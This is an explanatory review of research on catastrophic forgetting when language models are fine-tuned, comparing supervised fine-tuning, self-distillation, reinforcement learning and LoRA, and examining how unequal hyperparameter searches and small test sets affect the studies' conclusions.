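Part of the advantage of a larger search is luck. If all of a method's recipes are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 80 about 2.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the larger search gains 0.9 points without finding a better recipe. Doubling a search matters less. Joshi and colleagues tried 21 recipes for SFT and 42 for SDFT, because SDFT has an additional setting for how quickly the teacher follows the student. By the same calculation, the extra runs add about 0.3 standard deviations to SDFT's best score. They acknowledge that the larger search favours SDFT.

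Which recipes a search covers usually matters more than luck, because some recipes are better than others. *RL's Razor* ran a larger search for SFT than for RL, so a shortage of SFT runs can't explain why SFT did worse there. But no SFT run used a learning rate below 10⁻⁵, so the search would have missed any better run at a lower rate, however many other settings the researchers tried.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) plotted a frontier between learning and forgetting, but they tried very different numbers of settings for different methods. Their method works on a model with a large table of memory slots, and updates only the slots that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. They trained models on 1,000 trivia facts and measured earlier abilities with HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The settings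 they list give 12 combinations for their own method, 36 for LoRA and four for training all the weights, where only the learning rate varied.

They left out runs in which learning failed, and report that full fine-tuning broke the model at any rate above 5 × 10⁻⁶. Two of the four rates in the sweep were above that, so the frontier for full fine-tuning has at most two runs. Omitting the failures doesn't move the frontier, because a broken model is worse than the untrained one on both counts, but it does hide how narrow the working range was. Since even 2 × 10⁻⁵ was too high, the natural next step would have been to try several more rates below 5 × 10⁻⁶, along with different batch sizes.

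The compared runs also differed in that the model with memory slots was pretrained separately and started with better scores than the ordinary one. A plot of final scores includes this head start, while gain and drop measured from each model's own starting point do not. On a test of factual questions, the reported fall was 11 per cent for the new method and 89 per cent for full fine-tuning. With a gap that large, a fairer search might well leave the ranking unchanged, though it is harder to say how much of the gap would remain.

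Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did try to tune a rival method. They introduce gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). As in SDFT, a teacher copy of the model sees the example answer, but the student learns along that answer instead of generating its own attempt. One of their new tasks, LiveNews, has 400 questions about events after the models' training data ended. SDFT reached only 6 to 10 per cent on it, and GCD reached 38 to 46 per cent.

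A poorly chosen learning rate for SDFT could have produced this gap. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained SDFT at five or six learning rates per model, between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, and compared every run with a single GCD run at its default rate. The best rate for SDFT varied by model but helped only a little, and GCD outperformed every SDFT run. They were right to give the competing method more runs than their own, and the sweep is good evidence that the learning rate doesn't explain SDFT's failure to learn these facts.

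The sweep is weaker evidence about forgetting because it recorded accuracy on LiveNews but no scores on earlier abilities, so we can't plot its runs by gain and drop. It also covered only that task. On tool use, SDFT lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 52.6 to 35.1 per cent, which suggests that something went wrong in training, and no sweep tested whether another learning rate would have prevented it. Zhu and colleagues trained SFT, the other rival, without a sweep and at the same learning rate as GCD, so GCD's modest retention advantage over SFT was measured at only one rate per model.

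### When the gains don't overlap

On LiveNews with Llama 3.1 8B, SDFT gained 5.5 points and dropped 0.8, while SFT gained 48.0 and dropped 5.5. Zhu and colleagues say that SDFT kept the most "only because it barely learns". A fair comparison would need either an SFT run stopped at a gain of about 5 points or an SDFT run with a gain in the forties, though the sweep suggests that changing the learning rate would not produce such an SDFT run.

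Dividing the drop by the gain doesn't make the methods comparable at equal gains, because it assumes that forgetting grows in proportion to learning. The division gives 0.15 points of drop per point gained for SDFT and 0.11 for SFT, which seems to reverse the ranking. But in the MedCalc runs described earlier, general ability fell 31 points over the last 2.4 points of accuracy gained, so the average drop per point is a poor guide to the drop at another gain. Extending a fitted curve beyond its last run relies on a similar assumption. In such cases, the runs show that one method learned far more, but not which method forgets less at equal gain.

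A new task near its ceiling, the highest score training can plausibly reach, causes the opposite problem, because every method gains nearly the same amount. On a set of biology questions, Zhu and colleagues trained four models that started between 70.8 and 84.6 per cent, and SFT brought all four to between 85.9 and 87.0. For Qwen3-4B-Base, which started at 84.6, SFT gained 1.6 points, or nine more correct answers out of 583. GCD got two more right than SFT. A small drop on this task would therefore mean little, though a large one could still be a warning.

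### Small test sets

ToolUse, the tool-use test with 97 questions, appears in several of the main comparisons. At 70 per cent accuracy, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 4.7 points, so another 97 similar questions could easily give a score 5 points higher or lower. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 2,100 questions. The error in a difference between two models is usually smaller because both answer the same questions, but matching gains to within a point still means matching them to within a single question, since each question is worth about one point.

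A small difference in gain can decide which recipe is selected. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, two SFT recipes for Qwen2.5-7B differed by 1.03 points on ToolUse, or one question, averaged over three seeds. Choosing by gain alone picks the one that did better on ToolUse, even though it scored 9.3 points lower on earlier abilities.

The ToolUse test is based on a public dataset called ToolAlpaca, but 29 of its 97 questions are not in the original evaluation set. It also leaves out 32 of the original 100, many of which need several dependent calls and stay difficult after fine-tuning. The added questions are much easier to improve on. Every method is tested on the same 97 questions, so these changes don't directly favour any of them, but gains on ToolUse are probably larger than they would be on the original set, and gains from studies that use different versions aren't comparable.

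Repeating runs with new seeds doesn't remove this uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues trained with five seeds on ToolUse and found standard deviations below 1 point, much smaller than the 5.6-point gap between GCD and SFT on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The gap is therefore not an accident of one training run. But all five runs answered the same 97 questions, so we can't tell from them how the gap would change with different questions.

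With so few questions, researchers also find it hard to keep selection and reporting separate. If they choose the best of 21 recipes by its test score and then report that same score, it will be too high on average, because they have partly selected for luck on those questions. The method with more recipes benefits more. Joshi and colleagues avoided this on their other tasks. For science, they chose recipes with 100 questions and reported results on another 407. On ToolUse, they used all 97 questions for both purposes because a split would have left too few in each half, and questions held out from the training data were too unlike the test to be useful for selecting good models. As a check, they selected and reported on the full set for their larger datasets and reached the same conclusions as with a proper split. This supports the overall pattern, but is less reassuring about differences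 of a point or two on ToolUse.

### What a fair search costs

In their full search, Joshi and colleagues tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, with three seeds per recipe. For SFT and SDFT together on three tasks, this would come to 567 training runs for the 7-billion-weight model alone, each followed by tests in nine categories of earlier ability. They estimate that the whole study took about 3,000 hours on NVIDIA B200 processors.

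An equal tuning budget is harder to define when one method costs more per run than another. Joshi and colleagues estimate that generating the student's answers makes SDFT training 1.9 times as expensive as SFT, or 1.3 times once they include testing, which costs the same for both. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that SDFT training takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the running time. A comparison can therefore match the number of runs, which gives SDFT more computing time, or match computing time, which gives SFT more runs. Someone choosing a method for practical use should probably compare at equal cost, because the money saved on each run of the cheaper method can pay for a wider search.

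A warning sign that was cheap to measure during training would cut the cost further by letting researchers stop bad runs early. Joshi and colleagues checked whether the distance the weights had moved or the loss on the new task could serve as one. Neither differed noticeably between recipes that caused severe forgetting and recipes that didn't, so the researchers had to keep testing earlier abilities directly. To save money, they run fewer of those tests and try fewer recipes.

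The reduced search starts with the smallest batch size, 16, and the middle learning rate of the grid, 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the drop exceeds 2 points, the next run uses the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, it uses the middle of the higher rates. With seven rates, this takes three runs. The researcher then takes the run with the highest gain minus drop and repeats it with a batch size of 32. If that is better, the search over rates starts again at the new batch size. If not, the search ends.

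For SFT on the 7-billion-weight model, the larger batch never helped, so the procedure needed four recipes per task instead of 21. It matched the utility of the full search's best recipe on science and ToolUse, and fell 2.72 points short on the bar exam. The shortfall resulted from the 2-point threshold. The best SFT recipe for the bar exam used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and had a drop of 9.9 points, which its gain of 23.3 more than outweighed under the utility rule. The shorter procedure moved to lower rates after its first run, so it never tested that recipe.

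Joshi and colleagues evaluated the procedure retrospectively, on the same three tasks whose results had suggested starting with small batches and moderate learning rates, so it could do worse on a new task. Four runs also can't trace a frontier, so the reduced search is better suited to someone who needs one good model than to a study that ranks methods. Still, because the search takes only four runs, it is hard to justify a comparison in which the baseline had a single run at a default learning rate.

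## Does reinforcement learning still forget less once supervised fine-tuning is well tuned?

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes from two studies. Shenfeld and colleagues, in *RL's Razor*, compared frontiers built from dozens of runs of each method, and Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four models and three new tasks. In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues re-ran part of this work with gentler SFT recipes, and most of the gap disappeared. But their re-runs did not cover all of the earlier findings, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, still did better in some of the cases they did cover.

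### The case for reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, GRPO and SFT had separate frontiers between new-task accuracy and earlier abilities on all three new tasks for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. As GRPO's accuracy on the new task rose, its average score on earlier abilities hardly changed. SFT did worst on mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp fall in earlier abilities. On science questions and tool use, SFT kept those abilities better at modest gains, then lost them quickly as it approached its best accuracy.

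GRPO trains on the model's own answers and also lowers the probability of wrong ones, so either feature could explain its advantage. To separate them, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the science task. The first, a simple form of the older reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. The second, SimPO, is a relative of DPO that learns from pairs of correct and incorrect answers written by other models. The REINFORCE variant behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like SFT, so GRPO's advantage seems to come from training on the model's own current answers.

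Chen and colleagues trained their models on IFEval, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and Countdown (combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target). For SFT, they used answers generated by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model. The table shows gain / drop in points for the two larger models they trained.

| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
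| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Llama's MMLU result is the most striking, with SFT gaining 11.1 points and dropping 38.5, while GRPO gained 14.6 and dropped nothing. SFT learned less than GRPO there, so its greater forgetting can't be a result of learning more. The IFEval results are harder to interpret because SFT gained about 7 points more than GRPO on both models.

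The Countdown rows are probably unfair to SFT. Joshi and colleagues left this task out of their re-runs because the example answers released for it contain no reasoning. SFT on such answers teaches a model to write an equation without working it out, which may be why the model learned so much less from SFT than from GRPO. Training on these answers may also have damaged the model more broadly. On AlpacaEval, a test of conversational answers, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4 before training on Countdown, none after SFT and 42.0 per cent after GRPO.

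Chen and colleagues looked for the part of GRPO that protects earlier abilities. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except for Llama models on IFEval. They also tested REINFORCE, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare each answer with the group's average. Earlier abilities improved slightly in four of the six rows, but REINFORCE learned less than GRPO in all six, which weakens the evidence. They concluded that the remaining difference, training on the model's own current answers, explains most of GRPO's advantage.

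They also tested whether a smaller learning rate would help SFT. They ran Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers written by the original model, at their default rate of 10⁻⁴ and at 10⁻⁵, for two and for ten epochs. The smaller rate reduced the drop, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten epochs. If this held for SFT in general, better tuning could not close the gap.

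### The re-runs

Joshi and colleagues repeated four of these comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, using the released training data and scoring code. They trained every recipe for two epochs with three seeds. They first ran SFT with the settings from the released training script, then changed only the learning rate and batch size.

| Model and new task | Run | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain | Drop |
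|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | SFT, script settings | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 9.34 | 33.00 |
| | SFT, gentler settings | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 12.13 | −0.55 |
| | GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 11.95 | 1.22 |
| 8B, IFEval | SFT, script settings | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 22.56 | 25.92 |
| | SFT, gentler settings | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 18.16 | 1.60 |
| | GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 21.39 | 1.97 |
| 1B, MMLU | SFT, script settings | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 4.32 | 24.00 |
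| | SFT, gentler settings | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 6.23 | 2.72 |
| | GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 8.65 | 0.09 |
| 1B, IFEval | SFT, script settings | 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 26.25 | 20.77 |
| | SFT, gentler settings | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 24.61 | 3.88 |
| | GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 21.60 | 0.26 |

On MMLU with the 8B model, the gentler SFT recipe gained more than the script recipe and eliminated the 33-point drop. It also matched GRPO on both measures, allowing for the 3.9-point standard deviation in GRPO's gain across seeds. On IFEval with the same model, SFT and GRPO forgot similarly small amounts, but GRPO gained about 3 points more. With the 1B model, GRPO forgot less on both tasks. It also gained more on MMLU, but SFT gained 3 points more on IFEval.

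GRPO scored 16 to 34 points higher than the script recipes on gain minus drop. Against the gentler recipes, it led by 0.6, 2.9 and 5.1 points in three settings and trailed by 2 in the fourth. So GRPO still has an advantage, mostly on the smaller model, but it is much smaller than the original comparisons suggested. The advantage might be larger than measured, because the re-runs used an SFT recipe chosen to limit forgetting but varied only the penalty strength for GRPO.

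It is not certain which SFT learning rate produced the original results. The appendix by Chen and colleagues gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7B and 8B models, but the released script uses 5 × 10⁻⁵. The SFT runs probably used the script's rate, because the re-run at that rate lowered the MMLU score by 33.0 points, close to the published 38.5, whereas a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ lowered the 8B model's IFEval score by only 1.6 points. If so, the published comparison used a learning rate about ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO.

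The number of updates helps explain why the gentler recipes still learned so much. With 12,000 MMLU training questions, two epochs give at most 188 updates at a batch size of 128 and 1,500 at a batch size of 16. Averaged over the cosine schedule, the learning rates add up to about 0.0047 for the script recipe on the 8B model and 0.0075 for the gentler one. The gentler run could therefore have moved the weights further in total, but in many small steps. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that large steps do more damage for the same reduction in loss. On IFEval with the 8B model, the sum fell from about 0.005 to 0.002, and the gain fell by 4.4 points.

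These four comparisons changed the learning rate and batch size together, so they can't show which mattered more. Separate sweeps on Qwen2.5-7B suggest it was the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues found that, as long as the learning rate stayed below the level where severe forgetting began, a batch size of 16 matched or nearly matched the gains of larger batches without increasing the drop.

### Why the smaller rate failed before

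Chen and colleagues used a batch size of 128 for MMLU and IFEval, so their runs with a small learning rate had few updates. This plausibly contributed to their result but can't fully explain it, because they also tried ten epochs. The test probably used one of their 1- or 1.5-billion-weight models, since those are the ones with a default learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Self-SFT keeps every correct answer out of five attempts per question, so a model that answers about 40 per cent of MMLU questions correctly would have roughly two examples per question. Ten epochs would then come to about 1,900 updates, more than the 1,500 that worked for the 1B model in the re-runs.

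Two other differences may matter more. The successful 1B recipe used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the original test tried no rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Self-SFT also discards every question that the model gets wrong in all five attempts, and these are the questions it could learn most from. The re-runs instead tested SFT on a stronger model's answers, so the failure at the small learning rate may be partly specific to Self-SFT.

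Part of the original finding holds up, however. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the science task for a third epoch at low learning rates, the gains were only slightly larger and still smaller than those from two epochs at a higher rate. Both studies found that longer training doesn't fully make up for a low rate, but they differ on how much of the gain SFT has to give up by using one.

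### What the re-runs leave open

The objection that SFT needed better tuning is much weaker against *RL's Razor*. Its SFT search already included a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and one of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with batch size 16, a cosine schedule and two epochs. The second setup is almost exactly the recipe that Joshi and colleagues found best for SFT on science questions with Qwen2.5-7B. Joshi and colleagues didn't re-run the 3B model, the mathematics task or GRPO on any of the three tasks, so the separate frontiers for GRPO and SFT still stand. Mathematics is the most important omission because the gap was widest there.

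The two studies overlap on SFT alone, where their results disagree. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT sweep on a set of chemistry questions with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and reported that reaching high accuracy substantially reduced earlier ability at every size. Joshi and colleagues used the same questions with the 7B and 14B models. Their best SFT recipes gained 34.6 points on the 7B model and 26.5 on the 14B, while earlier ability dropped by only 1.4 and 1.3 points.

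Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as high accuracy. In the 7B runs, the SFT recipe with the highest gain learned 2.2 points more than the recipe with the best balance and forgot 7.1 points more. This extra forgetting would show up in a comparison at the highest accuracy but not at a slightly lower one. But Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the paper that introduced SDFT, even when they chose recipes by gain alone, and they don't know why. Their scores for the untrained model were close to the published ones (64.97 against 65.5 on average), so the difference probably arose in training rather than testing.

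Model size may explain some of the remaining gap. In the Llama re-runs, well-tuned SFT was close to GRPO at 8 billion weights and further behind at 1 billion. The 3B model in *RL's Razor* lies between them, so a real but smaller advantage for GRPO wouldn't be surprising. Two sizes from one model family are weak evidence, though.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses the same 3B model and science questions to measure how much fine-tuning degrades circuits, the groups of attention heads that together carry out a particular computation. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than SFT did, but it also learned the new task more slowly, so the result doesn't compare the two methods after equal improvement on the new task.

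### Supervised fine-tuning against self-distillation

SDFT gives a more direct test of on-policy training, since it uses the same example answers as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues, who introduced SDFT, chose recipes by new-task score and reported that on Qwen2.5-7B it was the only method they tried that improved on a new task without a significant loss of earlier abilities. Its advantage in learning depended on model size. On science questions, SDFT trailed SFT at 3 billion weights but led by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. They attribute this to the teacher, which has to use an example answer to guide the student, something small models do poorly.

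Joshi and colleagues reproduced the SDFT result on tool use, then found an SFT recipe that nearly matched it. SDFT raised the tool-use score from 41.2 to 67.4 per cent and lowered the average on six earlier abilities by 0.6 points. The SFT recipe, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, reached 66.3 per cent and lowered that average by 1.4 points. Of the two SFT recipes described earlier, whose tool-use scores differed by one question, this one caused less forgetting. The other used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, and about half of the forgetting it caused was on IFEval, where the score fell from 73.3 to 40.1.

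The same thing happened when they trained one model on science questions and then on tool use. With SFT at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model learned tool use but lost much of the science it had just learned. When they changed only the second stage, to a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, the SFT model learned both tasks and kept its earlier abilities about as well as the SDFT model did.

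For the full comparison, they chose each method's recipe by gain minus drop. The drop here covers all nine categories of earlier ability.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
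| Qwen2.5-14B, tool use | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, bar exam | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

On science and tool use, the methods were within about 1.5 points of each other by gain minus drop. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot less with both models, leading by 7.9 points at 7 billion weights and 7.1 at 14 billion. Much of the difference at 7 billion was in mathematics, where the MATH score fell by about 19 points after SFT and 2 after SDFT. But the IFEval score fell by about 23 points with either method.

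The small training set may be one reason why SFT struggled on the bar exam. It has 1,501 examples, so two epochs at a batch size of 16 give only 188 updates, compared with about 330 for science and 500 for tool use. With so few updates, SFT needed a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ to reach its best balance between learning and forgetting on the 7B model, and higher rates caused more forgetting. Many more epochs at a lower rate might narrow the gap. The bar exam results also mix recall with new learning, because many test questions are reworded training questions.

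These results most firmly support the claim that on-policy training tolerates a wider range of settings. In the sweeps on Qwen2.5-7B, the range of learning rates between mild forgetting (a drop above 2 points) and severe forgetting (above 12) was wider for SDFT than for SFT on all three tasks. When both methods forgot severely, SDFT usually lost less, especially on tool use and the bar exam. This is a practical advantage for anyone who can do only a few runs. But SDFT can still forget severely. At the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, scores on free-form tests fell by 20 to 49 points across the three tasks and both methods, while multiple-choice scores fell by only 3 to 8.

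It is less certain that the same holds for GRPO. *RL's Razor* found almost no forgetting over a fivefold range of learning rates, but it filtered out runs far from the frontier before fitting its curves, which makes failures hard to see. Joshi and colleagues leave the question open because their sweeps cover only SFT and SDFT.

### Whose answers the model learns from

Tuning SFT well doesn't make its comparison with reinforcement learning fair if the two methods learn from different kinds of answers. The REINFORCE variant in *RL's Razor* uses the same loss as SFT on answers that the current model has just written, so much of the apparent difference between SFT and reinforcement learning could come from whether the current model wrote the answers.

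Besides ordinary SFT and Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues ran Iterative-SFT, in which the current model generates new answers at the start of every epoch. They also ran SFT on the answers a GRPO run generated during training.

Training on the original model's own answers, as Self-SFT does, didn't reliably reduce forgetting. For Llama 3.2 1B on IFEval, the drop was 6.9 points with the model's own answers and 26.2 with the 70B model's. On MMLU the order reversed, with drops of 34.6 and 28.9. The model's own answers caused the larger drop in three of the six combinations of two small models and three tasks. These runs used the default learning rate for small models, 10⁻⁴, which did severe damage in the re-runs with the 70B model's answers. Self-SFT can also have several correct answers per question, so it may make more updates at that rate. The test therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of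 the answers' source from the effect of the amount of training.

Refreshing the answers each epoch, as Iterative-SFT does, made a clear difference. On IFEval and MMLU with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Iterative-SFT reached about the same accuracy as ordinary SFT or higher, with little or no forgetting. SFT on the GRPO run's answers gained slightly less than GRPO and forgot only slightly more. The Iterative-SFT result is a little puzzling because its first epoch uses the same kind of data as Self-SFT's. If the two used the same recipe, most of the damage in Self-SFT must come later, once its answers are out of date.

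To explain why fresh answers might help, Chen and colleagues built a small simulation that represented the model's answers as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They then moved the second curve towards a target. The version imitating SFT learned from samples of the target. With large steps, it lost 12 per cent of its overlap with the old knowledge by the time it learned the new task, and with small steps it failed to learn the task within 1,000 updates. The version imitating reinforcement learning learned from its own samples and kept the old curve largely intact, but it also began to forget when they moved the target further away.

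*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* points out that the SFT version sees only data from the new task, while the other version's target is a mixture that includes the old behaviour. Part of the protection in the simulation therefore comes from the target rather than from how the method samples. The simulation also tried only two step sizes for SFT, 15 times apart, so it has the same gap as the learning rate test on real models.

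Two experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, one in *RL's Razor* and one in the SDFT paper, compare sources of training answers more directly, with somewhat different results. *RL's Razor* trained a small network to sort images of handwritten digits into odd and even, counting any digit of the right parity as a correct label. SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement learning run itself. Labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused even less. In this toy case, training on good answers was enough to limit forgetting, even though the model didn't write them itself during training.

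The second experiment trained a language model on tool use. SFT on saved answers from the SDFT teacher did better than SFT on the original example answers, but not as well as SDFT. Better answers thus accounted for part of SDFT's advantage, and training on the student's own attempts added more. However, the comparison covered only one task.

An SFT baseline trained on bare answers can also look bad because the model learns to reason less, whatever the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical examples with no written reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy on the medical task itself from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and shortened its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent and shortened responses only to 4,180 tokens.

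Even good answers can suit one model better than another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same SFT recipe to train two models on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions, written by Qwen3-32B. One was Qwen3-14B-Base, from the same family as the teacher, and the other was Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 tests outside mathematics, while Qwen's fell on ten and rose on four.

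They explain this with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. There, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that leads to correct answers and keeps the language model's original preferences among them, while SFT strengthens only the strategies the teacher used. The student loses little if it already favours similar strategies, which is more likely when the teacher is from the same family. The mathematical model depends on simplifying assumptions, such as fixed internal features that don't overlap between training questions.

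Another possible explanation for the result is that Gemma had already been through instruction training and Qwen had not, so Gemma had more to lose on several tests. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, Gemma started at 52.3 and Qwen at 11.8, and both ended at 1.6. Some of the lowest scores are also weak evidence of lost knowledge. Both models scored exactly zero on multiple-choice science questions, far below chance, so they were probably failing to answer in the required format.

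The training recipes are again unequal in this study's comparison of GRPO with SFT. Cheng and colleagues ran SFT at one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for 117 updates, and GRPO at 10⁻⁶ for 200. The gains also differed widely. With Qwen, SFT raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 14.3 to 63.0 per cent, while GRPO raised it only to 33.1. GRPO forgot much less overall, but after GRPO on mathematics, Qwen's IFEval score still fell from 66.2 to 59.6 and its tool-use score from 30.9 to 22.7. In one tool-use example, the trained model made the correct call but then invented further steps of the conversation and repeated the call, and the scoring program marked the whole response wrong.

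## Does low-rank fine-tuning forget less, or does it only learn less?

LoRA has a reputation for protecting earlier abilities because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. But in many comparisons, LoRA also learned less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of all the weights. To tell whether LoRA forgets less for the same amount of learning, researchers have to compare the two methods at equal gains on the new task.

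### How LoRA limits an update

For an original weight matrix W₀, LoRA computes

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where r is the rank and α is a scaling number that the user sets. With a rank of 16 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, A reduces the 4,096 numbers entering the matrix to 16, and B turns those 16 into a correction to the output. Any two inputs that A reduces to the same 16 numbers get the same correction. Full fine-tuning has no such limit.

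B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Fixing W₀ doesn't protect old behaviour after that, because the model uses the sum of W₀ and the correction BA, and the correction also applies to old kinds of input. The rank limits how many directions the correction can take but not how large it can become, so LoRA can still badly damage old behaviour at a high learning rate.

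The same limits can also hold back learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on several tasks one after another. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Yet final average accuracy was 64.5 per cent with full fine-tuning and 59.5 per cent with LoRA. Since LoRA forgot so little, it must have learned the tasks less well in the first place.

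### The 2024 study

The claim that LoRA forgets less comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on programming and on mathematics. For each subject, they used either question-and-answer examples or up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, such as code files and mathematical web pages. They measured learning with HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for mathematics, and measured how much earlier ability remained with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

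"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks of 16, 64 and 256. After a learning rate search for each method, separate models were trained for 1 to 16 epochs on instruction examples, or on 0.25 to 20 billion tokens of text in continued pretraining. The paper's learning-forgetting curves therefore show the effect of training length, with each method's learning rate already chosen.

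At equal training length, LoRA usually learned less and forgot less. After 20 billion tokens of code, for instance, LoRA at rank 16 scored 16.2 per cent on HumanEval and 63.5 on earlier abilities, while full fine-tuning scored 26.3 and 54.5. The results are more mixed among models that learned similar amounts. The table pairs such models, using LoRA at rank 256, which learned the most.

| Training data | Method | Training length | New task | Earlier abilities |
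|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code examples | LoRA | 4 epochs | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| | Full | 8 epochs | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| Code text | LoRA | 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| | Full | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 | 59.9 |
| Maths examples | LoRA | 4 epochs | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| | Full | 2 epochs | 64.1 | 59.9 |
| Maths text | LoRA | 16 billion tokens | 20.3 | 62.0 |
| | Full | 4 billion tokens | 22.4 | 62.9 |

On code examples, LoRA kept 18.5 more points of earlier ability than full fine-tuning at the same HumanEval score, so learning less doesn't fully explain why it forgot less there. On code text, LoRA's advantage was under 2 points, and it needed five times as much training text. On maths text, full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less with a quarter of the text. On maths examples, the two methods nearly tied, with a pair of shorter runs favouring LoRA by about a point. Biderman and colleagues concluded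 that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for maths, and that the differences between datasets make it hard to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally.

Learning rates may explain part of the difference between code and maths in "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less". The paper judged learning rates by the new-task score, and the best rate for full fine-tuning was 5 × 10⁻⁵ on code examples and 10⁻⁵ on maths examples. If the main runs used these rates, full fine-tuning had a learning rate five times higher on code, where it forgot most. Two other rates also gave it at least 90 per cent of its best HumanEval score, so a lower rate might have let it learn nearly as much while forgetting less.

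### Sweeping the learning rate

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tested this by building frontiers from runs at several learning rates and from checkpoints within each run. They trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch on MetaMathQA, the same maths examples that Biderman and colleagues used. They ran full fine-tuning at four learning rates, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and LoRA at four, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, for each of the ranks 16, 64 and 256. LoRA had three times as many recipes, so extra tuning of full fine-tuning can't explain LoRA's result.

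Full fine-tuning with AdamW gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than LoRA. In similar experiments with a small GPT-2 model of about 123 million weights, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Raising the LoRA rank generally improved its trade-off, but not enough to match full fine-tuning.

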